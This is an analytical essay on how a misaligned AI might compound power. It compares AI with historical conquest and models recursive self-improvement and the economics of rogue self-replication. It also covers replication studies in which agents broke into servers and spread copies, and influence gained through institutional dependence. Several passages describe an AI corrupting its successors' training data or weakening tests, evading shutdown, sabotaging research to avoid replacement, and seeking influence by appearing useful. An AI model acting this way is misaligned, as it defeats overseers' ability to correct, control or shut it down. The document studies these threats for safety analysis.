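Conquest compounds only if a conqueror gains more from what it takes than it uses up in taking and holding it. Liberman (1996) concluded in *Does Conquest Pay?* that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. He studied the German occupations of the two world wars, the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr region in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. His conclusion contradicts the common view that conquest stopped producing a net gain once economies came to depend on skilled workers and trade, because occupied people can strike, hide or work badly.

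His argument concerns what an occupier can extract, but other states also react to occupation. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*, a critical review of the book, points out that Japan's expansion led to war with the much stronger United States. Soviet control of Eastern Europe led to NATO and an expensive arms race. An occupation can therefore be profitable and still leave the occupier weaker relative to its opponents.

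Destruction can make conquest unprofitable. In *Russia's Costly Conquest in Ukraine*, Kosenko and Liberman (2025) estimated that Russia held about 20% of Ukraine and doubted that these war-torn regions would become an economic asset. Russia has fought for years over the land it wants to use, whereas the East India Company took over Bengal's tax system largely intact.

Empires also tend to become harder to control as they grow. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk estimates that large premodern empires usually stopped growing at around 60 million people. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and split within a generation. The estimate is informal, but Kokotajlo agrees that communication gets harder and loyalty weaker as an empire expands, which would limit its size. Even Rome, which dominated the Mediterranean, faced the Parthian empire and Germanic tribes beyond its borders.

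### Which conditions carry over to AI systems

Conquest compounded when conquerors could use their gains to build military force, their opponents did not act together, and their overseers were too far away to stop them or profited too much to do so. Each condition applies differently to a misaligned AI system.

A misaligned AI system might turn gains into strength much faster than these conquerors did. Cortés had to win over the Tlaxcalans, and the East India Company had to train and pay soldiers who eventually rebelled. An AI with money could rent hardware and start new copies of itself within minutes. If the copies shared its goals, it would not have to persuade them to help.

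However, an AI system would probably find its gains harder to keep than conquerors did. They kept land productive by threatening the people who lived on it. An AI system running on rented machines has no soldiers to stop the owner from switching the machines off, so it would have to hide, attack through computer networks or find human allies. Kokotajlo suggests that a takeover might look like a conflict between two human groups, one of which has AI advisers who gradually become its real rulers. A system that already ran much of a large company or an army would have the kind of backing that Spain gave Cortés.

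The problem of divided opposition applies more directly to AI. Companies and governments may each want others to bear the cost of restraining a dangerous system, and some may prefer to profit from working with it. Governments today can warn each other within hours, which the Aztecs and Incas could not do. A system that threatened all humans might also unite them more easily than a conqueror united rival kingdoms. But they would first have to recognise the threat, and a misaligned system would have reason to conceal its aims. Even if they recognised it, they might not unite, since India's rulers had seen the East India Company's victories and still made alliances with it.

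Physical distance matters much less for AI, because people can monitor a system on the other side of the world. The equivalent problem is delay. The Regulating Act came 16 years after Plassey, less than the roughly 26 years the Company needed to double in size at the rate its revenue was growing. If an AI system's power doubled every month, a one-year delay would let it grow about 4,000-fold.

Parliament had decades to reverse the East India Company's conquests but chose to supervise them instead, partly because it shared in the income, so more speed would not have solved the problem. A company or government that earned large profits from a misaligned AI system could be similarly tempted to keep it running, even if it noticed the misalignment quickly.

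## AI systems that improve AI systems

Conquerors grew stronger by taking land and taxes from other people. AI systems could grow stronger by doing the research that produces better AI systems, which no empire could do. Many arguments for catastrophe from misaligned AI rely on this feedback loop.

### How the loop works

Suppose an AI company uses some of its chips to run AI researchers, and these researchers find a way to run the same model with half the computation. The company can then run twice as many copies on the same chips, and these copies can look for further improvements. Better software can also enable each copy to do research tasks that earlier versions could not. A company can use new software almost immediately, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. Recent work therefore focuses on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up dramatically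 with the same amount of compute.

AI systems could supply a very large research workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI's hardware can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. Models produced about 500,000 tokens per attempt on research tasks that take people about a working day, so the hardware could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers at leading AI companies. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's, and it includes hardware that OpenAI also needs for its customers.

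The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, so that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how one might happen. Yudkowsky thought a single project could improve its AI fast enough to leave everyone else behind. Hanson expected many organisations to build on each other's advances, which would stop any one of them from getting far ahead. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated the disagreement as a question about returns, meaning how much ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself.

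Economists now model the same question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that Good's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because ideas may get harder to find or some essential input may run short.

### The condition for acceleration

In the model that Ord and others adapted from Jones, the returns exponent is 1 + λ − β if AI systems do all the research using a fixed stock of chips. Here λ measures how much progress extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The percentage growth rate of A, the quality of AI software, is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if λ/β is greater than 1.

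The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If the ratio is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient, and the larger AI workforce can more than keep up as ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, efficiency rises by only 41%, the workforce grows too slowly to keep up, and progress slows.

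### Estimates of the returns to research

The table gives some of the historical estimates that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares. The last estimate is the paper's own. The ranges are 90% or 95% intervals.

| Software | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
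| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for training language models lies entirely above 1. That estimate may be too high, because compute grew rapidly during the period it covers and some of the progress attributed to software may have depended on having more chips. It could also be too low if, like most estimates, it leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run. The measures of research effort are also crude. For the middle two estimates, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field.

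*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages their results across three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If AI systems did all AI research and nothing else held them back, each doubling of software quality would take about 24% less time than the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

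This timetable depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. An average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Halving both values would leave the ratio unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. Training runs can last three months or more, so they would also limit how short a generation could be unless developers found ways around them.

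### The compute objection

AI research uses compute both to run experiments and to run AI researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. This depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If σ is above 1, a company with many AI researchers can largely replace experiments with careful thought, for example by choosing better ones to run. If σ is below 1, the amount of compute limits research progress, however many researchers there are.

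In the table's example, a company starts with one unit of compute for experiments and one unit of research labour, which are equally important and together produce one unit of research effort. The compute then stays fixed while labour grows.

| Research labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 266 |

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ/β to be above 1, as before. If σ is below 1, better software alone can't produce an explosion unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

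One study estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and labor can substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests the two are good substitutes. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

But larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of experiments each company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10, which the model does not allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

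The data are too weak to show which result is right. They include only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and only 10% for final training runs.

If experiments must grow with the largest models, more efficient software won't solve the problem, because it reduces the compute needed for both experiments and full training runs by the same proportion. Learning more from small experiments would help. If researchers could predict how a method would work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. That isn't always possible. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models,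 brings large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small gains with little.

### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

The standard model assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects this assumption because it implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

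The paper instead divides research into many tasks that all contribute to progress. If only efficiency improves, AI systems do their own tasks ever faster, but progress is limited by the tasks that only humans can do. If only capability improves, AI systems can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them and the total amount of AI work doesn't grow. A software-driven explosion therefore needs returns above 1 for both:

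binding returns = the smaller of efficiency returns and capability returns

The 1.07 in the table of estimates is the estimate for efficiency returns. Capability returns depend on how quickly the share of research that only humans can do shrinks relative to the growth of research effort, and on how much those human-only tasks slow the rest of the research.

The paper estimates capability returns from data collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes about half the time. The longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the mix of research tasks resembles METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI systems take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. After excluding the part of the trend due to more training compute, the paper estimates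 returns of 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22).

In simulations that varied the inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of runs, and efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80%, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. According to the paper, 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu's objection could still apply even if both returns were above 1.

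### How much AI research AI systems do

AI systems already do much of the work of AI research and development. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The share of research and development work that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day to run AI agents.

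Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research itself. AI systems have also improved at research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at these decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

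Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI systems would have to raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Each extra point on the index has typically required about 15% more effective compute, from more chips or more efficient software. If returns to research are 1, progress sustains itself when each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

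Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, when the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is roughly 9% a point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but that the gain per point is rising. The threshold is also uncertain, because it would fall to about 8% if returns were 1.89, the estimate for training language models.

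Researchers also disagree about how much a productivity gain speeds up progress overall. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take gains about ten times larger than those it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts that Anthropic staff became four times as productive, but guesses that making research labour about five times faster would be enough to double the pace.

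METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR also criticised the report for omitting the possibility that AI systems could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Faster progress alone does not show that the feedback loop is responsible. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the previous two years. But the speedup roughly coincided with new training methods and the rise of reasoning models, and AI systems wrote little of the leading companies' code at the time.

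### What a misaligned system could gain from the loop

The benefits of the loop go mainly to whoever controls the chips and the training process. Suppose a misaligned system escaped and ran on rented hardware with a thousandth of its developer's compute. If it had the same software and λ were 0.7, its research would progress about 126 times more slowly than the developer's automated research. It would also need a large cluster of chips to train a successor, and earning the money to buy one would take time.

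A misaligned system that stayed inside the company would avoid these problems, because the developer would supply the chips and data and pay for each new generation. The system would only have to influence its successors. Ord notes that a single unaligned system might be able to corrupt all later ones. For example, it could add training data that gave the next model its own goals, or weaken the tests meant to detect them. People might then give the new model more compute and responsibility because it was more capable, which would increase the power of systems that shared the original's goals.

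AI systems inside companies already have some of the access this would require. METR investigated the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents at AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing. Secretly shaping a successor's goals would be much harder. But according to Fortune, OpenAI has acknowledged that it does not yet know how to safely reach "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

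A misaligned system would also have to pass on its goals to each new generation. If each transfer had a 90% chance of success, the goals would have a 59% chance of surviving five generations and a 35% chance of surviving ten. A faster loop would produce more capable successors sooner, but it would also create more opportunities for the original goals to be lost.

### The problem of aligning a successor

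The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that this problem would discourage AI systems from improving themselves. In his view, a more capable successor could threaten the system that made it for the same reasons that advanced AI could threaten humans. The successor might have different goals and would be better at achieving them.

Suppose developers reward a system for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal because that is how it earned the reward. It then trains a more capable successor using the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster, and learns to value casting instead. The developers would consider this an improvement, but the successor would use up metal that the original system wanted to bend. To prevent this, the original system would have to find its own goal among billions of numerical parameters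 and copy it into the successor, which Salib says nobody knows how to do.

Similar failures have happened in experiments. Researchers rewarded a system for opening chests in a simulated environment where keys were scarce, and it learned to collect every key. It kept doing so in a new environment that had twice as many keys as chests.

Salib considers several ways around the problem. A system could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal were to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy would be a competitor. Running on faster hardware would be safer, but might mean building a chip factory, which people could notice. Salib argues that retraining itself instead of building a successor would not help either, because if retraining changed the system's goals, the new version would want to keep its new goals.

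He expects AI systems to learn to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to improve themselves before they can solve alignment. Most humans can understand the danger, few can advance AI, and none has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau once AI systems reach roughly human-level ability, at least if the systems have any say in it. This would give humans time to solve alignment first.

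AI companies may not give their systems a say in whether more capable ones are built. Salib accepts that humans could keep building more capable systems, but suggests that a few advanced systems might cooperate to sabotage the research. These systems would have another reason to do so, since developers tend to stop running obsolete models. AI capabilities have not plateaued so far, although GPT-4 could already explain the danger of self-improvement in 2024. This is only weak evidence against Salib's prediction, because current systems mostly follow human instructions when they improve AI and may not have lasting goals to protect.

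AI systems that didn't care about preserving their goals would have no reason to resist building successors. Developers might also favour such systems, because ones that resisted would be less useful for AI research.

Some improvements would not put a system's goals at risk. For example, a system could find a way to perform the same calculations with less computing power, then use the freed capacity to run more copies of itself without retraining. But this would improve only efficiency, so progress would eventually stall if the system still needed humans for essential research tasks. Only a system that could already do all the research could sustain the feedback loop this way, and it would still need efficiency returns above 1.

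Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI systems to accept the risk. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from instrumental convergence that systems able to improve themselves probably will.

Whether a misaligned system has reason to build a successor that may not share its goal depends on its chance of success without one. Suppose it has a 1% chance of achieving its goal alone, while a far more capable successor with the same goal would have a 50% chance. Building the successor is worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that it will share the goal. If the original system already had a 40% chance of success, it would need to be more than 80% confident that the successor would share its goal. A system that expected its developers to replace it within months would have little to lose, and so more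 reason to build a successor that it could only partly align.

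## Money, computing power and copies

An AI system could also gain power without building a more capable successor. It could earn or steal money, rent compute and run another copy of itself, and the new copy could then do the same. Exact copies would largely avoid the alignment problem that Salib describes, because they would have the same parameters as the original. In November 2024 METR named this danger "rogue replication", a term that covers AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

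In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, describes how an AI system might begin to accumulate power. It could find a way to run on a cloud provider's machines, by paying for them or by using someone's account without their knowledge. Its developer could then no longer switch it off, and it could go on to break into more hardware or find ways to get money, such as Bitcoin. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Some other experts consider this far-fetched.

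### Copies that pay for themselves

Whether the number of copies grows depends on what each one earns, what it costs, and how quickly people shut copies down. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose each copy earns $3,000 a month, costs $2,000 a month to run, and costs $2,000 to start. Its monthly surplus of $1,000 then pays for half a new copy, and the population grows at this rate:

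monthly growth rate = (earnings − running cost) / starting cost − share of copies shut down

If the number of AI copies would grow at a rate of 50% a month without shutdowns, and people shut copies down at a rate of 30% a month, the net growth rate is 20% a month and the population doubles in about 3.5 months. If people shut them down at a rate of 60% a month, the population halves in about 7 months.

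| Monthly earnings per copy | New copies each copy funds per month | 30% shut down a month | 60% shut down a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 1.0 | Doubles in 1 month | Doubles in 1.7 months |
| $3,000 | 0.5 | Doubles in 3.5 months | Halves in 7 months |
| $2,600 | 0.3 | No growth | Halves in 2.3 months |

An epidemic similarly spreads if each infected person infects more than one other on average. With monthly earnings of $3,000 and a monthly shutdown rate of 30%, the average copy lasts 3.3 months and pays for 1.7 new copies. At a 60% rate, it lasts 1.7 months and pays for 0.8, so each generation is smaller than the one before.

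Small changes in earnings or costs have a large effect on the surplus because it is the difference between two larger amounts. Cutting earnings by 13%, from $3,000 to $2,600, reduces the surplus by 40%, which stops growth if the shutdown rate is 30%. If earnings and costs per copy stay the same, growth is exponential, with a returns exponent of 1. At a growth rate of 0.2 a month, 100 copies become about 1,100 in a year.

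### What AI agents can earn

Much of the evidence on earnings comes from a simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and deals with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. According to Epoch AI, the score is the agent's final money balance, averaged over five runs.

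Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, or about $930 per simulated month. That wouldn't cover the $2,000 running cost in the example above. However, running one vending machine would probably take only a small part of a copy's time, so a copy might earn much more by running several businesses or doing better-paid work.

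AI systems have found real businesses harder to run. In mid-2025, Anthropic's Project Vend had its model Claude manage a store in the company's office for about a month. The shop lost money at first because of discounts and other errors, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The news site Futurism describes a similar trial at a newspaper, where one AI agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and lost it after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

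By mid-2026 Andon Labs had AI agents running physical shops. One of them, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales (between $4,000 and $5,000), according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence. Stock, rent and wages could easily use up that amount. Newer models don't always do better. Claude Fable 5 underperformed when Andon Labs tested it on Vending-Bench.

The agents in these experiments had advantages that a rogue system would lack. Their operators gave them starting money, and customers and suppliers knew that a real company was responsible for what they did. A rogue system might turn to crime, which doesn't require a good reputation. It might also use hardware that somebody else pays for. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a study by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, in which an experimental agent broke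 out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining on rented processors usually earns less than the rent, so it would be a poor way for a system to pay its own costs.

### Falling margins

Copies doing the same work would compete for customers. If every extra 1,000 copies lowered each copy's monthly earnings by $40, then at a 30% shutdown rate the population would level off at 10,000, where each copy earned $2,600. If people then raised the shutdown rate to 40%, the population would shrink to 5,000. A versatile system could grow further by moving into new kinds of work.

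Copies with the same goals could also agree not to undercut each other. The models in the vending competition tried to coordinate their prices by email, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs. Copies of one system might keep to such agreements more reliably than rival models do, but they couldn't stop other businesses from charging less.

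Competition from ordinary AI services would limit what rogue copies could earn. If a company can legally hire an equally capable AI agent for little more than its computing costs, it has no reason to pay a rogue copy much more than that. Rogue copies would then make almost no profit from honest work, even if there were very few of them. To make money, they would have to be better than the agents on sale, get their hardware more cheaply, or do things that those agents refuse to do, such as fraud. Rogue copies are therefore unlikely to grow for long through legitimate business alone, unless they run a model well ahead of those on the market.

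### The cost of starting and running a copy

The cost of running a copy depends on the size of the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that renting hardware for Qwen3.6-27B, a small model by Alibaba that anyone can download, costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,500 for a month of continuous use. A larger Qwen model needs hardware that costs $5 to $8 an hour, or about $3,700 to $5,800 a month. One machine can work on several tasks at once, which reduces the cost of each.

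A rogue system would also need somewhere to keep its money and a supplier willing to rent it hardware. Banks and other financial services check their customers' identities, and some compute suppliers do too. The UK government's AI Security Institute included simplified versions of these checks in RepliBench, a set of tests it published in 2025. Its 20 groups of tasks cover getting money and compute, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing the model on new hardware, and keeping access to that hardware.

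The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded in more than 60%. The models were best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

RepliBench's other published measure is more lenient, because it requires only one success in ten attempts. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding on 15 of the 20 groups. A system that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. Outside the benchmark, each failed attempt could cost money or alert somebody.

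A rogue system would also have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If four steps each work 60% of the time, all four succeed only 13% of the time, unless the system can retry the ones that fail.

Failed attempts make each new copy more expensive. In the earlier example, suppose only one attempt in three produces a working copy, and failures cost as much as successes. A new copy then costs $6,000 instead of $2,000, and each existing copy funds only 0.17 new ones a month. This is below the 30% shutdown rate, so the population would shrink. Identity checks can therefore stop growth even if some attempts get past them, though they would help less if a system could use accounts that people had already opened.

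### Breaking into servers

An AI system that took over other people's computers would not have to rent its own. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether AI agents could spread this way. They instructed each agent to break into a server through a deliberately flawed website and install a working copy of an AI model there, along with the software that lets it act. The agents had to find the flaw and do the rest by themselves.

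| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These percentages exclude attempts in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 attempts, and its success rate would be 15% if refusals counted as failures. Excluding refusals makes sense for judging what a misaligned system could do, since a system trying to replicate wouldn't refuse.

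The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they couldn't copy themselves and installed one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead. An agent that spread this way would put a different and usually weaker system in charge of the new machine, so the power gained would not necessarily serve the agent's own goals. The Qwen models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts, and a larger model released earlier succeeded in 19%.

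Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into a server in the United States and installed itself there. The new copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy there spread to a server in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. But in separate tests of the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

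A population can still grow with a low success rate if each copy can make many attempts. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one new copy. Successful replications took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations typically take 10 days to detect an intrusion, so copies might make many attempts before anyone stopped them. If the population doubled every hour, one copy would become more than a million within 20 hours, so suitable machines would run out long before a typical organisation noticed.

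The supply of GPU servers that such agents could reach and break into is probably small. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes and needs powerful graphics processors (GPUs), which most servers don't have. Air and colleagues expect that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Their agents didn't have to search, because the instructions named the target. Each test server had one simple flaw and none of the defences that companies normally use, such as systems that detect intruders.

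Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a similar prototype, a computer virus made by researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions. It uses AI models to break into computers, then runs those models on the infected computers' processors to work out how to spread further.

### Spreading across cheap devices

A model small enough to run on ordinary devices could spread to far more machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with products such as Android TV boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Small models could already do many of the individual steps of replication, but made mistakes when doing them all in order.

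Larger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight simulated Android devices on a test network in four of five trials. The devices had an access point that required no password, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

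Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability at this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They think small self-replicating models may be possible soon afterwards, and expect the population to double within days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device could become a million in two months, provided there were enough vulnerable devices.

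However, these devices would do very little work. Anthropic's researchers connected 15 TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and used them to run a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, generating 500,000 tokens, the equivalent of one day's human research, would take about 15 days. Models that fit on one cheap device are faster but much less reliable. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls his house lights, and it reported switching on a garage light that doesn't exist.

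### How copies could be found and shut down

Shutting down a population of copies could be much harder than shutting down one system. Air and colleagues point out that no single off switch exists once an agent has spread to machines with different owners. Even a few missed copies could multiply again, unless they were too few to cover the population's fixed costs.

The risk of losing every copy at once depends on how the copies are spread out. Suppose 100 copies each have an independent 30% chance of being shut down in a given month. Some will almost certainly survive, and they can use their surplus to replace the rest. But if all 100 run on one account that the supplier has a 30% chance of closing each month, their chance of lasting a year is only about 1%. Identity checks make it harder to spread copies across many accounts, so they increase the risk of losing every copy at once as well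 as the cost of starting one.

Experts disagree about how easy replication would be to detect. Those quoted by Live Science expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's monitored network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that organisations running AI systems routinely move large models, and that the agents they tested installed copies in many different ways, which would make a pattern harder to recognise. A copy might therefore attract little notice in the places best suited to running it.

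AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies as AI systems have become better at it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated replication as a capability that would trigger stronger safeguards, reduced it in 2024 to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require them, and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication from its tracked capabilities to a research category, so it no longer affects decisions about releasing models. The risk also depends on whether a system tries to replicate.

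By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Some models have tried when researchers set up situations that encouraged it. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and others in which researchers gave models access to a group of computers, and more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. Sceptics quoted by ABC News emphasise that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were working towards goals that humans had set.

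The scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* predicted that self-replicating rogue systems would emerge and spread from mid-2026. That was too early. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." But the scenario correctly predicted rapid progress in the abilities such a system would need.

### The gap between many copies and frontier hardware

Having many copies doesn't necessarily give an AI much power. If a million TV boxes each contributed as much as those in Anthropic's experiment, they would generate about 2.2 billion tokens a day. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's hardware could produce about 10 trillion a day, roughly 4,500 times as much, and from far more capable models. Copies on cheap devices might be very hard to eliminate and could do serious damage, for example by attacking other computers, but they would struggle to compete in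 AI research.

Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted by Live Science, thinks a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too much hardware. Air and colleagues accept that hardware is a barrier but expect it to weaken as smaller models improve. A rogue system might also switch to a smaller model. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that the best openly available models were four to eight months behind the best private ones, so copies of an open model would probably face companies and governments with better AI systems.

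Training a leading model would be harder still. Some developers use clusters of 100,000 chips or more. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, 100,000 high-end chips would cost about $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion a year. In the earlier example, where each copy has a surplus of $1,000 a month, at least 180,000 copies would have to spend all of it on the cluster, leaving nothing to replace the 30% of copies that people shut down each month. Few suppliers could provide that much hardware, and they would want to know who the customer was. As with the research loop, a misaligned system might therefore gain more by staying with its developer.

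## Influence gained because people come to depend on AI

A misaligned system that stays with its developer can become more powerful without stealing money or breaking into servers. Companies and governments may give it tasks, access and authority because it does useful work. The more they rely on it, the harder it becomes to take these things back.

### How dependence protects a system

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to schedule operations. The system does this well, so managers also let it order supplies and assign staff. The people who used to do these jobs leave, and the hospital redesigns its procedures around the system. Removing it in the first year would have cost $1 million, but removing it after five years would cost $20 million, because the hospital would have to train people to do work that nobody there remembers how to do.

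Suppose the system would do $50 million of damage if it were misaligned. Managers who weighed only these costs would remove it in the first year if they thought the chance of misalignment was above 2%, but after five years they would remove it only if they thought the chance was above 40%. The system would have become much less likely to be removed without doing anything to resist removal.

In growth models, dependence on an AI system mainly reduces the rate at which it loses responsibilities. Suppose a system's responsibilities would grow by 20% a year if people never took any away. If people take away 30% a year while the system is easy to replace, its responsibilities shrink by 10% a year. If they take away only 5% a year once it is hard to replace, its responsibilities grow by 15% a year. The system reaches a critical size when it becomes hard enough to replace that its responsibilities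 grow instead of shrinking.

This loop is slower than copying software because each cycle lasts until people trust the system with something new, which may take a budget year or the length of a contract. A hospital also has a limited number of tasks to hand over, so a system that already did most of them could grow much further only by spreading to other institutions. If the system does what the hospital wants, the supplier benefits most from the hospital's dependence because it can raise the price. A misaligned system could use that dependence to pursue its own objectives.

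### Systems that are useful in order to gain influence

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) explains why training might produce systems that exploit this loop. Developers search through huge numbers of possible systems and keep those that perform well. A system that wanted influence would also perform well, because good performance would get it deployed and trusted. Its results would look the same as those of a system that only wanted to do the job.

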